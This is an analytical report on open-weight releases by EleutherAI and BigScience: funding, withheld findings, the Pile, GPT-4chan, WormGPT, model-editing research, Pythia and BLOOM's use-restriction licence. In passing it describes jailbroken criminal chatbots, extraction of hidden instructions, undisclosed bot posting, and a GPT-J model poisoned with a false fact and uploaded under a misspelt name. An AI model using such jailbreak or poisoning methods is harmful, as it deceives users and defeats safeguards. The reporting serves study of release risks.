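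Some funders drew a similar distinction. A member of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on catastrophic risks, recalled turning down an application from Leahy because EleutherAI's work looked mostly like research into making AI more capable, though the fund would gladly have paid some of the same people to work on alignment. After the institute later turned to interpretability, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $2.6 million over three years for that work. Biderman described the funding process as pleasant and very easy.

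One of the group's defenders on LessWrong asked what its leaders could have done once the project had gathered momentum, and whether they were supposed to delete the server or tell people who had worked for months that the model should not be released. Another reader thought the question described a general way that people end up creating catastrophic risks. Companies can face the same problem, but they can pay staff for work they shelve, while volunteers get their reward when other people use what they made.

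### What the group held back

EleutherAI accepted in principle that some models should be withheld. In the 2021 post, members said they would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", for instance one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. This limit had no practical effect, since a quadrillion parameters is 50,000 times as many as in the largest model they ever trained and more than 5,000 times as many as in GPT-3. They did not name a lower threshold or a test that a smaller model would have to pass.

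Leahy gave better evidence in a 2022 interview. He said the group had discovered at least two ways of getting more out of language models before anyone else, and had kept them secret because the implications alarmed them. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. This makes the model much better at arithmetic and logic. EleutherAI published the idea later. Leahy did not name the other discovery, though he has written that the group delayed or never released several findings. If he is right, unpaid people gave up credit for an important discovery, which a sceptic would not expect of a group driven by prestige. However, this is his own account, and he could offer only one possible witness, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to whom he believed he had shown a draft. The delay also can't have achieved much,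 since researchers at Google published the same technique in January 2022.

EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters, although it had set out to match GPT-3 and by July 2021 had code that could train a model of that size. Leahy has said that the group would not release anything that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The retrospectives give more ordinary reasons for stopping. Chips were scarce, key people had taken jobs elsewhere, and by the end of 2022 other developers had released models as large as GPT-3, so researchers no longer depended on volunteers for them. Members could then do the research they had wanted the models for. A wish not to speed up progress was at most one motive among several, and the others would probably have been enough to keep the group from training a larger model.

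EleutherAI worked in public, which made secrecy difficult. Phang and colleagues say that members thought seriously about releasing major models and datasets, but that in open research "we cannot apply similar scrutiny to all discussion". They relied on community norms instead. Anyone could read and search the chat, including the failed experiments and half-formed ideas that a company would keep private. When the group left the progress charts for GPT-NeoX-20B on a public page to see who would notice, the first person to notice was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. Leahy later said that his next organisation could keep secrets in ways that "wouldn't be possible at a volunteer driven open source community".

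Working in the open also meant that a single member could undo someone else's precaution. In July 2021 OpenAI released some image-generating models on the understanding that they could produce only a fixed list of everyday objects and animals. Six days later an EleutherAI member combined them with another OpenAI program, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, to make pictures of almost anything from a written description. The second retrospective presents this as a triumph. OpenAI had evidently misjudged its own models, and its safety check had failed within a week.

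### Leahy's change of course

"It may have been a mistake to release GPT-J," Leahy told the same interviewer. On balance he thought it was not, because researchers had used the model for good work and he had learned a great deal by building large models himself. But he did not think people who disagreed were unreasonable. He strongly disagreed with newer open-source groups, some of them offshoots of EleutherAI, that wanted to release everything.

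By then Leahy had moved on to a new organisation, Conjecture. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a post by two anonymous writers, describes it as a for-profit start-up that he founded in late 2021 with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour to work on alignment. Leahy said EleutherAI's volunteers were brilliant but hard to manage, and dull jobs such as fixing bugs often never got done. He hoped that a business would be easier to sustain and staff. Conjecture kept its research private by default, a rule he compared to wearing a seatbelt on every journey although it is rarely needed. He had heard that safety staff at Google's DeepMind met resistance when they asked to keep an important paper private, and he wanted a company where nobody would lose standing for asking.

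Leahy therefore adopted stricter precautions when he left a volunteer collective for a company, the opposite of what the claim about profit predicts. This was partly because a company can require its employees to keep secrets and can pay them whether or not they publish. The two anonymous critics suspected another reason. They wrote that a cynic would notice that Leahy championed openness when it brought rewards at EleutherAI, and secrecy when he was working among more cautious people. Leahy denies that his beliefs changed much and says EleutherAI always judged each release on its merits. The 2021 post supports him on the principle, but not on how often EleutherAI decided against release.

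According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he ran the company Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws prohibiting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to their elected representatives. Leahy testified before a Canadian House of Commons committee in December 2025 and a Senate committee in April 2026.

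### Biderman's defence of open models

Biderman had offers from AI companies in 2022 too, but turned them down because she didn't think it would be right to stop working on open source AI. Her case for openness depends less on whether a given model is harmless than on who controls the technology. In the published version of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, of which she was a lead author, Black and colleagues find it curious that the organisations warning against public release still use language models themselves. These organisations, they write, "are claiming that *other people* should not use them." They argue that governments and large companies are far more likely than a random individual to cause large-scale harm.

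That is hard to dispute for any single actor. But there are a great many individuals, and publishing the weights does not weaken governments and companies, which can download them too. The argument about scrutiny is stronger. At the time, GPT-3 was the only larger language model that members of the public could use, and they had to pay for it and could not see its training data. Outsiders needed a company's cooperation to check its statements about its model. EleutherAI had made the same complaint in its first retrospective, writing that firms have "explicit incentives to downplay risks and discourage security probing". Its members thus shared the critics' concern about the profit motive and treated it as a reason to publish.

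The institute has kept to this position. On its website, EleutherAI says that decisions about AI should not be left to "the employees of a handful of companies that develop them for profit", and that independent researchers must be able to study systems as they grow more powerful. Nora Belrose, who led its interpretability work, wrote that too many people concerned with alignment think open models are bad for the world, and that she disagreed "pretty strongly". Leahy and Biderman disagree less than their present jobs suggest. Leahy wants to stop people from building a kind of system that does not yet exist, while Biderman wants outsiders to be able to inspect current systems. They are more likely to clash over models that are more advanced than current ones but short of the kind Leahy wants to stop, and the 2021 post gave no rule for those.

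### The Pile and the Common Pile

EleutherAI's openness caused it the most trouble over its training data. OpenAI had published few details of GPT-3's training data, so in 2020 the volunteers collected their own text and called it the Pile. Its 22 sources included medical and scientific papers, court opinions, patents, Wikipedia, selected web pages, computer code, film subtitles, chat logs, the proceedings of the European Parliament and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They also included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Shawn Presser had assembled from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated copies.

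EleutherAI documented the Pile, its training dataset, in a paper and a separate datasheet. Companies trained their own models on the Pile, and in 2023 journalists and authors used the public record to find out whose books were in it. That August, a Danish rights holders' organisation had Books3, the part of the Pile containing those books, removed from the site that hosted it, although copies had long since spread. In October, former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee and several other authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI in New York, then dropped EleutherAI from the case.

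The Pile does badly if caution is measured by what a developer withholds. The volunteers knew where the books had come from, included them anyway and made them easier for everyone else to use. But they also disclosed that they had included them, which most companies training on similar material did not do, and authors can object only to uses they know about. The lawsuits punished disclosure along with copying. Biderman has said that they made companies much more secretive about what they train on but did little to change it.

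In June 2025 EleutherAI and a group of academic and industry partners published a replacement, the Common Pile. It holds eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it either out of copyright or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. To test it, they trained two models with 7 billion parameters, which did about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size. Leahy had struggled to get volunteers to do this kind of slow, unglamorous work, but by then the institute had paid staff. Using freely licensed text addressed the copyright problem, but a model could still learn dangerous information from it, such as how to make a poison from a chemistry paper. EleutherAI tackled that problem in a separate experiment, published two months later, on filtering dangerous material out of training data.

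## What other people did with EleutherAI's models

When EleutherAI published its language models, its members predicted that safety researchers would benefit more from them than people with bad intentions would. Nobody can check this prediction entirely fairly, because researchers publish what they do with a model and most abusers don't. But two cases of abuse linked to GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model EleutherAI released in June 2021, became widely known, and outsiders examined both.

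### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, spent about three months building a model he called GPT-4chan. He fine-tuned GPT-J on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and white supremacist views. Other researchers had already collected and published the posts. Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on the board without disclosing that they were bots.

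Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reported that ten bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods and accounted for about a tenth of all posts on the board. Users noticed the surge in posts and argued about whether a government agent or a team was responsible. The bots were recognizable because they often posted messages with no text, in imitation of users who post only a picture.

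On 3 June 2022 Kilcher described all this in a video and put the model's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where anyone could download them. He also published code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, notes that he did not run advertisements on the video, so it earned him no extra income. He called the project a prank. In the written discussion on his public chat server, people talked about the implementation and the test scores, and nobody raised possible harms. Connor Leahy, by contrast, had invited objections to his copy of GPT-2.

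*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a case. Kilcher had contacted its staff before the release, and one of them later wrote that they should probably have asked him to wait until the site had a way to restrict downloads. The company first decided to keep the model online, provided the page carried clear warnings and visitors could no longer try the model in their browsers.

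In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's page, KCramer asked Kilcher why letting the model post 30,000 times unfiltered had seemed a good idea. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that he thought the posting was "pretty bad and inappropriate" but that the model could help researchers study toxic speech. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wanted the site to adopt the access rules of medical databases, which require users to describe their research and sign an agreement first. Another reader pointed out that switching off the browser version did not address the main danger, since anyone with the weights could generate and spread posts automatically.

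Hugging Face added a registration system within four days of the video and blocked the model soon afterwards. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, the company said it could not find a licence or registration method that would limit the model to research. Users had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the block. One of them put a copy on the Internet Archive and posted the link in the same thread.

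On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deceptive posting. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Liang and Reich accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to learn to detect it, and they did not criticise EleutherAI for publishing GPT-J.

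Kilcher asked his critics to name a harm GPT-4chan could cause that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words could not cause just as well. The Gradient replied that GPT-4chan saved a would-be harasser several steps, because it produced hate speech without further training and came with instructions. That is a good argument against Kilcher's release, but those were his additions to GPT-J. EleutherAI should be judged on what GPT-J added to GPT-2, which was already public and which extremists could fine-tune to write propaganda. GPT-J was four times as large and wrote more coherently, which probably helped the bots pass as people, but Kilcher could have staged a cruder version of the prank without it.

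The supposed benefit to research was slight. Kilcher reported that GPT-4chan scored a little higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The Gradient points out that all three did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, because the wrong options are misconceptions that models learn from people. Fine-tuning that merely made the answers more random would therefore have raised the score.

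EleutherAI could not stop the prank once it began. GPT-J had been public for a year under a licence that allowed any use, so Kilcher did not breach its terms. He might have breached a licence that prohibited harmful uses, like the one BigScience attached to BLOOM that summer. A company that ran the model on its own servers could have cut off his access after the first few hundred posts.

Later imitators did not need EleutherAI's models. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a developer who posts as v2ray announced two newer models trained on 4chan, though not on /pol/. One was based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. Both companies had released these base models as open weights.

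### WormGPT

In July 2023 SlashNext, an email security company, described a chatbot called WormGPT that a seller was advertising to criminals on a hacking forum. SlashNext wrote in *WormGPT* (Security Boulevard, 2023) that the chatbot was based on GPT-J, but did not explain how the company knew. Its researchers asked WormGPT for an email pressuring an employee to pay a false invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive". Many news reports about criminal chatbots repeated the story.

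A month later the chatbot's developer, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, told the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2023) that WormGPT had used GPT-J since its launch. He would not discuss where its models came from. The best independent evidence comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study in which four computer scientists at Indiana University obtained as many such tools as they could. They paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

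| Point | The seller's account | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | GPT-J since the launch | SlashNext said the same without giving evidence; Lin and colleagues could not check |
| Extra training | A very large dataset | SlashNext reported that the training "allegedly" concentrated on malware |
| Customers | About 200 by early August 2023 | Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September, worth $28,325 |
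| Ability | Malware that nearly all antivirus programs would miss | SlashNext obtained one convincing fraudulent email |

The gap between 200 customers and 84 payments may mean that the developer exaggerated, or that some customers paid earlier or by other means. His statement about GPT-J is plausible. The model was old and modest by mid-2023, so he probably didn't name it to impress buyers, and as a base model it had never been trained to refuse requests. But several competing products were secretly passing their customers' questions to OpenAI, and a seller doing that would have had a reason to name a different model.

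Whatever model the chatbot ran on, its developer told Krebs on Security that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its maker's rules. He also said he was not doing it for the money, although a licence cost between €500 and €5,000. After the bad publicity, he began blocking some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and later closed the project.

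Lin and colleagues identified the models behind seven other criminal chatbots. Six ran on OpenAI's models and one on a modified version of Meta's Llama 2. Three of the seven had not clearly revealed their model, so the researchers trained a program to recognise a model from its answers. The program could choose from six models, including GPT-J, and it matched none of the three chatbots to GPT-J. The researchers also found 198 free tools on two public chatbot-building sites. All but two used models that OpenAI or Anthropic ran on their own servers.

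These figures probably understate how much criminals use open weights. The two sites offered mostly company models, and somebody who downloads a model and runs it at home doesn't need to advertise. Still, people who wanted a criminal chatbot in 2023 usually used a company's product. Open weights made more difference to whether anyone could shut a chatbot down later. In January 2024 OpenAI retired some of its older models, and three of the chatbots stopped working. Nobody can disable a chatbot that way if it runs on a downloaded copy of GPT-J.

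The products were also not very good. Lin and colleagues asked people to pick out the fraudulent emails from a mixture. The participants recognised 78% of those written with the criminal chatbots, against 69% of fraudulent emails that predated such models. None of the attack programs that the chatbots wrote for two known software flaws worked on the affected software. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* reports that many users of criminal forums were sceptical too.

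CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes two products sold under the WormGPT name after the original was gone. A researcher at the security company Cato Networks got them to reveal their hidden instructions and found that one, advertised in October 2024, used Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. The other, from February 2025, appeared to be little more than Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to ignore its restrictions. The security firm SOCRadar found no verifiable link between websites selling access to WormGPT and the original developer. It suspects that the sites either resell a jailbroken model or take the money and deliver nothing. In February 2026, a forum user claimed to have published the customer database of one such site, with more than 19,000 accounts.

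### Research on GPT-J and GPT-Neo

Model editing is the clearest example of research that needed the weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and two colleagues tried to find where a language model stores a fact. They gave a model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly continued with "Seattle", and recorded its internal activity. They then added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer gave the right answer, and restored the original activity one place at a time to see which places brought "Seattle" back. The most important places were in the middle layers of the model, at the last word of the subject's name.

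They then changed the weights of a single layer at that point to alter individual facts. After one such edit, the model treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, even when the question was worded differently. None of this was possible through OpenAI's API. The team did much of the work on GPT-2 and used GPT-J to show that the method also worked on a larger model. In a follow-up study, Bau's laboratory edited thousands of facts at once in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest model.

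Because the weights were public, other researchers could also look for weaknesses in this work without needing permission or access from the original team. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-J and found that it was a poor guide to which layer to edit. A fact could be easiest to change in a different layer from the one where the tracing located it.

The same technique can also be misused. In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security used it to plant a false fact about the first Moon landing in GPT-J, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. The altered model behaved normally on other subjects. Mithril did this to demonstrate the danger, but it was also developing a product for verifying where models come from. Research on open models can help both defenders and attackers, so counting papers is not enough to distinguish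 the two effects.

Some studies needed EleutherAI's training data as well as its models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested how much of the Pile, EleutherAI's public training dataset, the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J had memorised. They gave the models the beginnings of passages from the Pile and checked whether the output matched the rest word for word. They estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the dataset, and found that larger models memorised more. Memorisation is a privacy concern because training data can contain personal details. Outsiders could not have measured it on GPT-3 without that model's training data.

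### Pythia

EleutherAI designed its Pythia models for questions of this sort. Stella Biderman and colleagues trained two models at each of eight sizes, one on the original Pile and one on a version with duplicate passages removed. Within each version, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. The team saved each model at 154 stages of training, so that researchers can find out when it acquired an ability or an undesirable behavior, and what text it had just been trained on.

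In one of their own experiments, they went back to a late stage of training, replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and trained the model again from there. The new model showed less gender bias on standard tests. In another, they tested whether a model is more likely to memorise passages it reads early or late in training. The order made little difference, so a developer cannot prevent a model from memorising sensitive text simply by changing when the model reads it.

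The share of safety research that relied on EleutherAI's models is hard to estimate, because download counts do not show why people wanted a model and many papers test several models. Leahy instead described the group's effect on careers, saying in 2022 that five of its core members had changed jobs because of it and that four of them had gone into alignment. That is a small sample, and Leahy was defending his own project.

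By 2025 safety researchers had largely moved on to companies' open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, which were far more capable. Google DeepMind had published a large set of tools for examining Gemma's internal activity. Researchers still used Pythia to study how models change during training. In 2025 one group released dozens more Pythia training runs with different random starting points, to test whether earlier findings were due to chance in a single run.

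### Controlled access and other models

Some of the research could have used a model rented through an API. For example, Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, used a GPT-Neo model to write stories while it trained a filter to catch descriptions of people getting hurt. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it hostile on unrelated subjects. They did their main experiments through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service and used Qwen to check whether the effect also appeared in open models.

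Studying a model's internal activity requires more access, but not necessarily a public download. Bau's laboratory later helped build the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service that keeps large models on its own computers and lets scientists read and alter the models' internal activity remotely. The service shows that controlled access is technically possible, although the models it hosts are already public. It depends on a multimillion-dollar public grant and began operating only in 2024. EleutherAI had no such resources in 2021.

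A cheaper method would have been to send the weights only to researchers who applied. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners kept that model private for the months OpenAI needed. Meta tried the method on a much larger scale with its first Llama model in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. A few trusted laboratories can probably keep a model private for a while, but EleutherAI would have had to share its weights with so many researchers that they would probably have leaked.

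Keeping GPT-J private would also have become less useful after May 2022, when Meta let anyone download similar models with up to 30 billion parameters. For roughly the year before that, EleutherAI's models gave researchers and abusers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Researchers did the early work on editing and memorisation during that year, and Kilcher built GPT-4chan at the end of it. When WormGPT went on sale in 2023, its developer could choose from several stronger open models, so the release of GPT-J two years earlier made little difference to what criminals could buy.

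On the known cases, EleutherAI's prediction was right, though by a smaller margin than a list of papers suggests. Much of the editing research would have gone ahead on GPT-2, and a cruder GPT-4chan could have been built on it too. The prediction still holds because the known abuse did limited damage, while the research produced methods that other scientists later tested and used. Undetected spam or harassment could change that judgement, and EleutherAI had no way to monitor it.

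The case for Pythia is much stronger. Its models were weaker than others already available when most people began using them, so they offered spammers almost nothing. But researchers who wanted to know when a model had learned a particular sentence had few alternatives to Pythia until around the start of 2024, when other developers began publishing their training data and copies of their models saved during training.

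## BigScience's BLOOM and its licence against harmful uses

BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022, about a month after Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, under a licence that would have forbidden Kilcher's bots. BLOOM was far larger than GPT-4chan. It had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and worked in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it, whereas Meta had given its similarly sized model only to researchers who applied.

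BigScience set out to be careful. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), who were among the organisers, contrast the project with a "train first, ask questions later" approach to AI. If noncommercial developers take more care than companies, the difference should be easy to see in BLOOM.

### A state supercomputer and a company's staff

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, and staff of the two French public bodies that build and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. They discussed what AI researchers could do with the machine's nearly 2,700 graphics chips, and soon settled on training a language model with about 100 billion parameters. Companies were training such models in private, so neither other researchers nor the people the models were most likely to harm could oversee the work. The French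 state granted the computing time. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the final training run used 384 chips for three and a half months.

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues could confirm that 365 of them contributed to the released work. Contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end. Most of them had joined without pay, either to learn something or because they believed in the project's goals.

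BigScience sold nothing and had no investors. It was not a legal entity, because founding one would have taken too long and required many participants who worked for companies to get formal approval from their managers. But it relied heavily on one company, Hugging Face, which supplied the chat server, the storage and some of the computing. Two Hugging Face employees managed the project, one of them full-time. The volunteers made decisions by consensus, and when that was too slow to meet a deadline, Hugging Face often stepped in with its own resources. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without that help. Le Scao and colleagues also thank other companies for their support, including Airbus, Orange, Renault and Ubisoft.

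Hugging Face stood to gain from BLOOM because a well-known free model brings visitors to its website. But the company got no exclusive rights, since anyone may run BLOOM and charge for the service. The project was noncommercial in its purpose and in its largest expense, computing time, but less so in its management.

BigScience also had deadlines, although it had no rival to beat. The supercomputer was available for a limited period, and the training text had to be ready in time. The organisers would have preferred to settle the rules for handling data before collecting it, but the groups had to do much of both at the same time, which did not always go well. EleutherAI had felt similar pressure after its promise to CoreWeave.

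### The charter and the working groups

BigScience began with ten working groups and ended with thirty. Some designed and trained the model, while others worked on data sources, privacy, law, bias and the project's carbon emissions. At a week-long event, 30 legal scholars studied how different countries' laws applied to language models. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model, so much of this effort went into questions a group in a hurry could have skipped.

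One group drafted an ethical charter. Members debated it in fortnightly meetings and written comments, then adopted it through a questionnaire. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the text. The charter names five values as ends: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Four more, such as transparency and multilingualism, are means to those ends, and the project could replace them. Any member who disagreed with a value had the right to object.

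The charter gives little guidance for cases where openness and responsibility conflict. In it, BigScience commits to releasing the model openly while "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model", but gives no rule for deciding when the risks would be too great. BigScience also concedes that it cannot predict every use, and refers readers to the licence and the model card. Pistilli and colleagues, all of whom worked at Hugging Face, accept that a charter is hard to enforce on its own. Public release had been the project's goal from the start, so BigScience had only the terms of release to decide.

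### The ROOTS dataset

BigScience was most careful about its training text, ROOTS, a collection of 498 datasets totalling about 1.6 terabytes. Participants and partner groups picked 252 of the sources themselves, partly at events they organised with communities such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. They asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. They kept the sources separate until the last stages of preparation so that they could trace each text and respect the terms attached to it.

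BigScience released the BLOOM model but withheld part of ROOTS, the text used to train it. The public could download only 223 of the 498 datasets. BigScience held back the other 275 because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the owners, and invited researchers who needed the whole collection to apply. EleutherAI, by contrast, had let anyone copy all of the Pile, including pirated books.

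These standards did not cover everything. To get enough text for a model of BLOOM's size, BigScience took 38% of ROOTS from OSCAR, a collection of pages copied from the web. It had no way to ask the millions of people who wrote them for permission. BigScience used a program to delete text that matched patterns for personal data, such as social security numbers, even though some matches were harmless. It ran the program only on OSCAR, which it judged to carry the highest privacy risk. BigScience warns in the model card that BLOOM may contain personal information.

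Fluent speakers of each language also helped set filters to remove spam and garbled pages. The filters were designed to keep text written by people for other people to read, whatever its subject, because the participants wanted to control content through their choice of sources. The project therefore had no filter for material on dangerous subjects, such as how to make a weapon. The participants had also hoped to set up an international organisation through which owners of text could control its use, but they could not fully establish it before training began.

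The choice of languages was also a precaution. Most large models were trained mainly on English, so speakers of other languages got less from them and had less say in how they worked. BigScience began with eight widely spoken languages, added more on the advice of language communities, and let any three fluent participants add another if they took charge of its sources. But English still made up about 30% of ROOTS, while Africa's Niger-Congo languages made up about one part in 4,000. BLOOM translated well between French and English but very badly between Swahili and Yoruba.

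### Bias tests and the model card

BigScience published a model card with BLOOM, a document that describes how a model works, what it is for and where it fails. The card warns against using BLOOM for medical, legal, political or financial work, and against scoring people for jobs, credit or education. It lists spam, disinformation, harassment, impersonation and surveillance without consent as misuse. Few buyers of a company's model at the time could have learned so plainly which uses its makers considered it unfit for.

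Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM for bias with 1,677 pairs of sentences in English and French. One sentence in each pair expressed a stereotype, such as "Women can't drive", and the other made the same statement about a different group. Asked which was more likely or realistic, BLOOM chose the stereotype about half the time in both languages, as an unbiased model would. The researchers call this evidence of limited bias, but warn that the test covers only two languages and a narrow range of situations. BLOOM may also have been guessing, since its average score on several ordinary language tasks was close to chance. On a separate set of English tests, it was average for bias and slightly more toxic than average.

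BigScience also tested BLOOM on translation, summarising and programming. It reported no test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, and no result that would have stopped the release. EleutherAI had tested its largest model in much the same way, though BigScience examined fairness more closely.

### How the licence works

BigScience's main protection against misuse was a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, which lets anyone use a model for free but forbids listed harmful uses. Researchers had proposed such licences in 2018, and the RAIL initiative, which promotes them, helped write the one for BLOOM. BLOOM's licence lists 13 forbidden uses and is dated 19 May 2022, when the model was still training, so BigScience settled the list before it had a finished model to test.

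| Subject | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Crime and abuse | Breaking any applicable law; exploiting or harming minors; defaming or harassing people |
| Deception | Spreading verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others; impersonating people; publishing machine-written text without saying so |
| Personal data | Producing personal information that someone could use to harm an individual |
| Discrimination and manipulation | Discriminating on legally protected grounds; discriminating or causing harm on the basis of behaviour or personality; exploiting vulnerable groups |
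| Decisions about people | Fully automated decisions that damage legal rights; medical advice or interpreting medical results; policing, justice, immigration or asylum |

The licence borrows from some software licences, which require anyone who shares a changed version of a program to pass on the original terms. Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM into a customer-service chatbot and sells it to shops. The company can charge any price, but it must give each shop a copy of the licence and make the 13 restrictions an enforceable part of the contract. If a shop uses the chatbot to impersonate people, the company can take action for breach of contract. The shop must also impose the same limits on anyone it passes the model to.

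The duty covers direct copies, but it also applies to a company that keeps BLOOM on its own servers and sells access, and to a developer who trains a new model to imitate BLOOM using text that BLOOM has generated. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict a user's access remotely, though it has no practical way to do this once the user has downloaded the model.

### Who could enforce it

The arrangement is weakest at the top of the chain. If the company in the example leaves out the restrictions, the shops have promised nothing, and only the original licensor can act. The licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience". The project's informal structure made it easy to join but left nobody clearly responsible for protecting the model. The participants had no organisation, budget or lawyer in common, and a court would first have to work out which of several hundred contributors,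 or which of their employers, owned any rights in the model.

It is uncertain whether anyone owns a model's weights. Software licences usually rely on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects numbers that a computer has calculated. If it does not, the licence may still bind, as a contract, a person who accepted it, but probably not someone who got the weights from a third party. National laws also differ. German courts have treated a breach of an open source licence as copyright infringement, while in France a claimant must choose between copyright and contract. Pistilli and colleagues describe these differences but leave enforcement outside the scope of their paper.

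To enforce the licence, somebody would also have to discover a breach. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, support such licences but call the means of detecting breaches "severely lacking". A program can search public code for a licensed model, but it cannot easily tell what people do with the model, and small research groups have nobody to monitor its use. No lawsuit over BLOOM's licence has come to light.

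If Kilcher had built his bots on BLOOM, he would have broken the licence's clause on undisclosed machine-written text, and probably the one on harassment, so his critics could have cited a rule. But Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan without such a rule, and the copies that people already had could not have been recalled under any licence.

Pistilli and colleagues expect people to follow a RAIL more out of habit than because a court forces them to. Programmers widely respect the terms of common software licences without being sued, because each licence is associated with well-known norms of behaviour, and people could come to treat a RAIL the same way. This is plausible for organisations with a reputation to protect and a legal department. A hospital's lawyers, for example, would probably stop it from using BLOOM to interpret test results. But a harasser who is already willing to break the law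 has little reason to obey a licence, so the licence mostly restrains less malicious users.

### Adoption after BLOOM

The licence spread quickly at first. In August 2022 RAIL published a general version for other models with almost no changes. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted similar licences on Hugging Face in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), and repeated the count on a larger scale in a 2025 paper.

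| Date | Share of licensed models with a RAIL | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1% | 209 |
| January 2023 | 10% | 4,035 |
| January 2024 | 24% | 41,700 |
| 2025 | 12.1% | roughly 78,000 |

The number of such models nearly doubled after January 2024, but their share halved because the number under other licences grew faster. The fall was probably somewhat larger than it looks, since the 2025 paper used a wider definition that included licences such as Meta's Llama licence. Ordinary open source licences covered 61.5% of licensed models in 2025. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licences with use restrictions on 17.8% of models, and Google's separate policy for its Gemma models on another 3.4%. These figures are hard to compare with the earlier counts because they cover foundation models, the general-purpose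 models on which others build.

The totals also overstate how many developers chose a RAIL. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar licence in 2022, and image generators soon became the most common kind of model with such terms. Anyone who fine-tuned one had to keep the restrictions, so some developers inherited the terms rather than choosing them. By number of downloads rather than models, RAILs ranked fourth in early 2024, behind two standard open source licences and the Creative Commons family.

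Many users drop the terms they are supposed to pass on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, they removed restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases by publishing the result under more permissive terms. The figure includes other kinds of restriction, such as bans on commercial use, and many of the removals may be careless. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes a similar drift among models adapted from other models, even those based on Gemma, whose terms also require people to pass on the licence. Someone who downloads a relabelled copy may never learn that the restrictions exist.

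Companies adopted use restrictions as readily as noncommercial groups did. Meta, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released models with lists of forbidden uses, and some of the wording closely resembles BigScience's. Mistral, Alibaba and IBM released prominent models without such lists. A developer's commercial status was therefore a poor guide to whether it restricted use.

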